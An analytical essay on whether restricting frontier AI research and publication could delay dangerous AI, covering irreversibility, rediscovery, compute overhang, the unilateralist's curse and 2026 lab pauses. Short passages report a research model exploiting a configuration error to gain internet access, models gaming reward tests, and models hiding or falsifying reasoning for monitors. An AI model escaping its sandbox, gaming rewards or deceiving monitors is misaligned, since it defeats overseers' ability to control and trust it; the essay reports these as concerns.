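The premise that nobody can take back an idea has the most careful support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 developments that could weaken that ability. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks.

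Barnett rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse. Two concern ideas: continued algorithmic progress, and new paradigms that need far less compute or gain more from long reasoning. The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a system that can run and copy itself without human help. A model also counts as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of a harmful successor.

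Models are on the list because a developer can't prove to a rival that it has deleted one. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap external drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Ideas also weaken controls, because better methods shrink the facilities that officials have to find. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, governments can probably find every relevant data centre, mainly through its electricity supply, as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of eight chips uses too little electricity to be found this way.

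Barnett rates a failure of the research restrictions themselves as difficult but not impossible to reverse. This makes sense because a government can repair a weak agency, though it can't make people forget what they discovered in the meantime.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a clear point of no return. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, but none of the paper's five recommendations restricts research now. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres. The analysis supports preparing for a ban more directly than imposing one, though algorithms would keep improving during the preparations.

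Similarly, a laboratory that withholds a single result can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. That favours withholding when in doubt, provided nobody else finds the same thing in the meantime.

### Will others find the idea anyway?

The main objection to restriction is that somebody else will make the same breakthroughs. Researchers around the world read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same failures, so they tend to think of the same remedies. When one group holds back, another finds the same remedy a few months later. The second group may be less careful, and it also takes the lead. On this view, restriction gives up the benefits of openness and gains almost no time.

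Much historical evidence supports the objection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In cryptography, unusually, we can measure how much time secrecy gained. By 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. Secrecy delayed public knowledge by four to six years, in a field with few researchers outside government.

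Modern AI has many more researchers, and the delays are shorter. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, but it didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. In January 2025, a little over four months after o1's debut, it released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method, which relies on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach the same week. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

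Four months is probably too short an estimate for an idea that nobody has announced, because OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and that results improved as the model spent longer thinking. Reuters had reported on an earlier stage of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023, 14 months before R1. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. On the other hand, DeepSeek had published its main reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, well before o1 came out, so one of the ingredients was already public. Releasing a product seems to have revealed more than any paper did, which is a problem for companies that hope to sell a model and keep its method secret.

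Methods also spread when researchers move to competing companies and take their experience with them, or when someone steals files. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

All these cases show what happens when one group keeps a secret and everyone else keeps working. A general ban would also reduce the number of people looking. Suppose 20 teams are searching for an idea and each has a 10% chance of finding it per year. The average wait until somebody succeeds is about

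1 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.5 years.

The average wait grows by only about ten days if one team stops, but it grows to five years if 18 do. The example treats the teams as equal and independent, so it would overstate the delay if the two remaining teams were the best.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference between one team and nearly all teams. They accept that no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they guess that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the police and intelligence agencies few offenders to pursue. The number of people to deter may be manageable. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and repeat a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier progress.

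The countries that don't join matter more than the individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Giansiracusa calls a slowdown "literally impossible" and doubts that Elon Musk would take part, let alone China. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, repeats Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. The objection is therefore very strong against secrecy at one company, fairly strong against a national ban, and much weaker against a global ban that governments enforce, though no such global ban exists or looks likely soon.

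### Stored-up compute

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models, and when the pause ended or somebody broke it, they could put all those chips into much larger training runs.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each year the chips available for training double and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows sixfold. If a five-year halt stopped algorithmic progress and large training runs but not chip production, developers would end it with 2⁵ = 32 times as many chips. That increase equals log(32)/log(6), or about 1.9 years of normal progress. If developers could use all the chips at once, the halt would have delayed AI by about three years, and almost two years of progress would come in one step.

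OpenAI may have gone through something like this by accident. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the company's pretraining loss fell suddenly because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and had plenty of unused compute for larger runs. The writer doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing. If it is right, AI doing research contributed less than it might seem to the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured, and the acceleration is a small example of how quickly a delayed programme can catch up.

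A ban could deal with stored-up compute by limiting chips too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI services. Governments could also lift the limits gradually instead of all at once. The worry about stored-up compute is therefore a good argument against restricting only research, or restricting it for a short fixed period, but a weaker one against restricting research and chips together.

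### How long could a ban last?

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a credible international ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, because people would fear prosecution and social stigma and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how seriously people take enforcement.

The guess makes it possible to extend the earlier example, in which a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and governments forbid training runs above 10²⁴. Let *r* be the yearly factor by which better methods reduced the compute requirement before the ban, and *e* the share of research effort that remains. If the speed of progress varies with effort to the power *a*, the cap holds for

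*t* = log(100) / (*e*ᵃ · log(*r*))

years. When *a* is 1, progress is proportional to effort. When *a* is ½, it follows the square root, so a tenth of the effort still produces almost a third of the progress. The square root is a simple way to allow for duplicated work and for the chance that the researchers who give up are the ones who contributed least.

| Yearly fall in required compute before the ban | Compute cap alone | 10% of effort, proportional | 10% of effort, square root | 1% of effort, square root |
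|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 42 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 20 years | 6.3 years | 20 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 11 years | 3.6 years | 11 years |

Every version of the ban gives Amodei's extra year or two, but only the more optimistic ones give the decades that Scher and colleagues want to be ready for. If 1% of the research effort remained and progress were proportional to effort, the formula would give more than 400 years in the 3-times case, which shows that its extreme results deserve little weight.

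If the capability needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, every figure in the table halves. The formula also treats progress as smooth. If somebody found a method on the first day of the ban that cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, as the transformer did, the 13 years would shrink to about seven and a half. A method that cut it 100-fold or more would end the protection at once.

Automated research could undermine these figures even more. If AI systems made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, a cut to 10% would leave total research effort at its pre-ban level, and only the first column of the table would apply.

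### When would the time be worth most?

The idea of a pause dates from an open letter in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei says that studying them to learn about the dangers of powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei now wants companies to slow down, and outside evaluators to confirm that they are taking enough time to make their models safe.

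Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue nearly the opposite about timing. They think governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Both arguments are reasonable. Safety researchers learn more from a year spent with stronger models, but a ban is easier to enforce while models are weaker and fewer people know the methods. If governments wait until extra time would be most valuable, they may no longer be able to get it.

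If powerful AI is decades away, a strict ban seems hard to justify. It would deprive people of useful technology for many years, and safety researchers would be studying systems that might not resemble the dangerous ones. But the wait would most likely be that long because important ideas are missing, so withholding any one of them could delay powerful AI considerably. Together, these points support Barnett's preparations, which would sacrifice less, and perhaps caution over a few exceptional results, more than they support a general ban.

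The case for restriction is strongest if powerful AI is a few years away and still depends on ideas that people have to find. A delay of two or three years would then be a large share of the time remaining, existing models would be good enough to learn from, and only a limited number of researchers would have to comply. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, which would fit this description.

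If recursive self-improvement has already begun, rules about papers matter much less, because a company's own AI systems can look for unpublished methods and the company need not publish what they find. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* estimates that the returns to AI research are probably high enough for automated research to keep accelerating. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI does the research. Scher says that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to detect, especially if they are small enough to run on a home computer. He also says that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. For now, the strongest systems run in the data centres of a few companies, so regulators who want to limit their use in AI research have only a few places to inspect.

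Anthropic's leaders now direct their proposals at this use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and a belief that companies can build it safely. But Amodei wants legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Under the related proposal from OpenAI's Pachocki, each company would promise not to cross a shared limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. The delay would then last as long as the safety work takes, provided a company in a hurry can't decide for itself that it has met the milestone.

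## Is it imprudent for a single laboratory to go ahead?

A company that decides for itself whether its models are safe enough is also deciding for its rivals and the public, who would share in any disaster. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed choices of this kind in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Laboratories usually reply that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful.

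### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details. Whenever any one of several people can take a step alone, the person with the most favourable view of it decides for all of them. The more people there are, the more likely that person's view is to be mistaken.

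Suppose ten laboratories find the same method, publishing it would be a disaster, and each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. To reduce that chance to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 1%. One overconfident laboratory can also keep the risk high even if the others are careful. If nine laboratories had an error rate of 2% but the tenth had one of 40%, the chance of publication would still be about 50%.

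These figures hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers, run similar safety tests and hire from one another, so their judgements are correlated. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall back to 10%. If they reached a common verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. But correlation also makes agreement less reassuring. A majority of the ten would wrongly approve the step about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent, whereas all ten would wrongly approve it in one case out of ten if their errors were identical.

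Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the evidence first, defer to the group, or adjust their own judgement because others held back. This adjustment can be large. Suppose a step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each laboratory judges correctly 90% of the time. A laboratory that judges the step safe should be 90% confident that it is. If it learns that another laboratory judged the step dangerous, its confidence should fall to 50%, and if a second did too, to 10%. The adjustment should be smaller if the laboratories' judgements are correlated. A laboratory should make no adjustment for a rival that held back only for lack of money.

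The curse also works in reverse. If all ten laboratories had to agree before any could publish, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe, useful method dangerous, they would block it 65% of the time. So the argument supports pooling judgements more than it supports giving the most worried laboratory a veto.

The analysis fits publication better than private research, because a single published paper is enough to spread an idea permanently. A laboratory that develops a breakthrough in private can still stop, although rivals learn where to look even from a product announcement, as OpenAI found with o1. The philosophers' model also assumes well-meaning people who make honest mistakes, whereas an AI company has a financial incentive to believe that its next step is safe.

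### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic has made the most detailed case for going ahead. In September, Amodei described the company's course as a middle way between not building AI at all and building it too fast, and added in the November essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

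Amodei calls the resulting strategy a Race to the Top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. It also asks recruits who chose it because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to a tension, because leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

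In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a reason to want several developers at the frontier, but each additional developer makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

An example with invented odds shows why careful laboratories might race even if all of them would prefer to wait. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% if everyone waits for better safety methods, 80% if a careful laboratory leads and 60% if its rival leads. If both race and are equally likely to win, the chance is 70%.

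| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory waits** | 95% | 60% |
| **Laboratory goes ahead** | 80% | 70% |

The best choice depends on what the rival does. If *q* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting gives a good outcome with probability 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), and going ahead gives one with probability 0.80*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*). Waiting is better only if *q* is above 40%. A laboratory that puts *q* at 30% estimates a 70.5% chance of a good outcome from waiting and 73% from going ahead, so it goes ahead. Its rival thinks of itself as the careful one and is equally distrustful, so it also goes ahead. By their own estimates, both now have a 70% chance of a good outcome, instead of the 95% they would have had if both had waited.

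More competitors make waiting harder to justify. With nine competitors who are each 90% likely to wait, the chance that all nine wait is 39%, just under the threshold.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used the 80% and 60% figures to defend Anthropic, arguing that a company with those beliefs would be making a bad bet if it stopped alone. The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on the gap between the two numbers. If a laboratory saw a 75% chance of a good outcome with its rival in the lead, instead of 60%, it would prefer to wait as long as it thought the chance of its rival also waiting was above 14%. Companies have obvious reasons to overrate their own care, and if two competitors each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

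In this example, a laboratory that knows its rival will wait has no reason to go ahead, so trustworthy proof that both are waiting would solve the problem. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But if the winner also earns hundreds of billions of dollars, going ahead may look better whatever the rival does, and the companies would then need an enforced rule.

The example also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can promote good practices from second place. On this view, *q* falls each time the careful laboratory goes ahead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes trying to raise it. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon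 as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Many employees of frontier AI companies want some form of joint restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, who direct the research in question. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, wanted laboratories to start designing these tools before the government became involved. By September, a headline by Curi,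 Mills and Fried (2026) read *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

OpenAI began to slow down in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, rapid progress in its own research, and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. It wrote that its stricter security had been very costly and had delayed frontier research.

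A second pause followed in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training had resumed by late October. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the same event in more alarming terms, as a model circumventing security safeguards. In both accounts, OpenAI paused after its own system misbehaved, so the pause is better evidence of how it responds to an incident than of whether it would wait without one.

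On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By that estimate, Anthropic is risking between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

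Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in legislation. According to the commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

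### How much did the slowdowns cost?

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median of only two or three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The setback is so small because researchers can keep testing methods and improving existing models during the delay, then use what they learn in the postponed run.

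The 14-day wait could matter more, but only if Anthropic repeats it for every new model. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because AI research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

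The two analyses agree closely, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. The medians also come from very wide distributions. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for Anthropic's 14-day wait to gain the extra year Amodei hopes for.

Other doubts are less technical. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. Weeks before Anthropic announced the delay, METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Investors didn't seem to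 mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

A slowdown can be useful even if the company gives up little by it. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice, and better protection for model weights would reduce the risk of theft even if the delay gains little time. In the payoff example, though, rivals are persuaded by a pause only to the extent that the company sacrifices something or they can verify the pause. A company that waits when it has almost nothing to lose gives its competitors little evidence of what it would do with a decisive breakthrough.

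Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss would give companies something more definite to observe in one another. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable in the next stage of training.

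### Companies founded to find a missing idea

These slowdowns apply to large training runs at two companies. Several newer companies were started by people who think large training runs of the present kind won't be enough, and a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't stop them from looking for something better. They also add to the number of independent judgements about whether to go ahead. If five more laboratories joined the ten in the first example, each with the same 10% error rate, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would rise from 65% to 79%.

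Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build only a safe superintelligence, to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect both from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described poor generalization as the most fundamental problem and indicated that he had ideas about it but wouldn't discuss them, because researchers no longer share all such ideas freely. He had also become less sure that a company should work in private until superintelligence is ready, and saw more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it does and respond.

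The company's plan is a pure example of the careful-leader argument. Secrecy keeps a possible breakthrough away from less careful developers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether safety really is ahead. A small group who share a theory may well all accept its mistakes.

Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in 2025, took a more open position. It promised to publish papers and code often, and to share code, data and model specifications with outside alignment researchers. One of its researchers, Rafael Rafailov, argued that year that the first superintelligence would be a superhuman learner, so the company has been interested in at least one of the remaining breakthroughs. This openness gives safety researchers more to work with, but if one of the papers contained the missing idea, everyone would have it.

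Other founders reject the worry. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, believes language models can't lead to human-level intelligence but systems that learn how the physical world works might. He favours open research, and in 2024 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Rich Sutton of Oak Lab has gone further and argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this without fear.

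Either of them may be right about the danger. But they illustrate the unilateralist's curse well, since neither would see much reason to withhold a breakthrough that Sutskever might keep secret. A voluntary agreement among worried companies leaves the decision to the people who aren't worried. These start-ups have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, so although they could probably discover a new method by themselves, they would find it harder to turn it into the world's most capable system before anyone else noticed.

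### Dissent inside and outside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a post, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His reply is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the careful-leader argument,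 because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not know how to make what it is building safe.

On 24 November Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies' most capable internal models were too unsafe to release. The technical reasons, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, are that stronger models get better at exploiting flaws in the tests that reward them, and that some appear to hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

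The sources were anonymous and made up a small fraction of the staff, so the report can't show how common the most severe view is. Neither company dismissed the concerns. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down even when doing so hurt the company. Parekh suggests that without government action, worries inside the companies may be the next best means of slowing the industry.

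Staff also disagree about what a good outcome would be. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. The disagreement matters for the payoff example, which assumes everyone means the same thing by a good outcome when a careful laboratory leads.

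In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Departures could slow a company that depends on a few hundred key researchers, and may give the public information that the company's announcements leave out. But the people who remain may be more optimistic. If departures raised each laboratory's chance of wrongly judging a step safe from 10% to 15%, the chance that at least one of ten laboratories went ahead would rise from 65% to 80%. Whether a worried researcher does more good by leaving therefore depends on how much influence they have over the decision to go ahead. A pretraining researcher like Coxon takes valuable skills out of the race by leaving, while someone in Hubinger's position may be able to delay a model by staying.

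## What do AI researchers publish and withhold today?

Machine learning has a strong tradition of openness. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in support of a new journal that anyone could read for free. In 2018, more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write or review for a subscription journal that the publisher of *Nature* was about to launch. Most authors post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet checked, on a free public server, often months before a conference accepts it. The International Conference on Learning Representations publicly posts submissions and their reviews. At NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, about half of accepted papers came with code in 2018 and about three quarters in 2019.

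University researchers still largely publish their work openly. The companies that train frontier models increasingly don't, although they are best able to find out whether an idea works at scale.

### GPT-2 and the first publication norms

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

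In August, without waiting for OpenAI, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They got most of what they needed from the paper, since GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of a known network. OpenAI's caution therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. But the paper had already made public the more important idea, that a plain language model picks up new abilities as it grows.

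The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, then tried to develop norms for such decisions and published six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. It treated openness as a spectrum and expected full publication to be right in most cases. In other cases, researchers could delay release until defences existed, until a date announced in advance, or until a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. They could also release the work in stages, publish only part of it (for example, an insight without the trained model), or share it only with trusted colleagues.

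The Partnership acknowledged several difficulties. Someone who finds a software flaw can warn the company that can fix it, but nobody can fix people's inability to recognise fake videos. It is even less clear whom to warn about a method that makes all AI more capable. Restraint can also fail if only one group shows it. An organisation might delay a system to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar one without them, and a researcher who withholds a discovery might lose credit for it. The Partnership also foresaw companies using social responsibility as a pretext to protect their intellectual property. It suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise on hard cases, but they would have no power to stop a paper.

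### What conference reviewers look for

In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. That year the conference's chairs rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. A year later they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

Ethics review at NeurIPS begins when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. Specialist ethics reviewers then write an assessment of it against the conference's code of ethics, and the chairs decide whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The code deals mainly with harm to identifiable groups. Reviewers may ask whether the people in a dataset gave consent, whether the authors paid their annotators fairly, or whether a system would help with surveillance, discrimination or weapons.

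This screen excludes, almost by design, research that speeds up AI in general. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application, but they need not warn, for example, that a better general method for training networks could help somebody make deepfakes faster. By that standard, a method that cut the cost of training tenfold would require little disclosure.

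One practical reason for the exemption is that most machine learning papers aim to make something work better, so a rule about general acceleration could flag much of the conference. Reviewers would also struggle to rank the papers by danger, because a method's value may show only in training runs far larger than the authors can afford. The Partnership on AI noted that researchers seldom have training in risk assessment, and that a published discussion of harms could give ideas to people who want to cause them. It suggested that authors might submit such discussions confidentially.

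Conferences also have little control over whether an idea spreads. The preprint is often public before reviewers see the paper, so a rejection hurts the authors' careers more than it limits who can read the paper. A company that wants to keep a method secret doesn't submit it.

### Disclosure after GPT-4

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, the mixture of training data and the training compute. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all of these, along with the network's design and the training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the stronger reason for the time being, and that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly.

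| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated) |
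| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 billion (5 billion per token) | "Trillions" | 2.1 million H100-hours |

Even two of these numbers are useful to outsiders. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter per token its training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1. Outsiders have had to guess the figure for GPT-4 and most leading American models since, which is one reason estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much.

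**OpenAI** publishes long safety reports on its leading models but says little about how it trains them. It disclosed more about gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. In the documentation, OpenAI lists the number of attention heads per layer (64) and names the technique that lets the model read up to 131,072 tokens at once. It also released the software that splits text into tokens. A competent engineer could work out most of these details from the downloaded files, so OpenAI gave away little by publishing them. The training data is harder to reconstruct, and OpenAI describes it only as a text dataset with trillions of tokens.

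**Anthropic** publishes its safety research but keeps product development private, according to *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), a blog post by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved there from Google DeepMind. He wrote that the company publishes safety work because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how, and that it counts training the best models as product development, not research. Carlini had not yet started at Anthropic and had received some special assurances, so he was not speaking as a long-serving employee. But his account fits what Anthropic has released since, including recent statements about training compute and loss that give results without methods. Under this policy, Anthropic would keep a remaining breakthrough secret unless it regarded the breakthrough as safety work.

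**Google DeepMind** became more restrictive after a long period of openness. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, relying on current and former researchers, reported a six-month embargo on some papers. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarizes their claims that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research, but it neither confirmed nor denied the six-month embargo. A month before that report, Carlini had written under his own name that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He worked on the security of AI systems, so the stricter process evidently affected safety research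 as well as commercially valuable methods.

The embargo didn't end publication on the remaining breakthroughs. In November 2025 Google researchers presented Nested Learning, a method aimed at continual learning. Outsiders can't tell whether managers considered the work harmless or commercially unimportant, or had already delayed its publication. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, so a paper that comes out six months late may describe something competitors already know.

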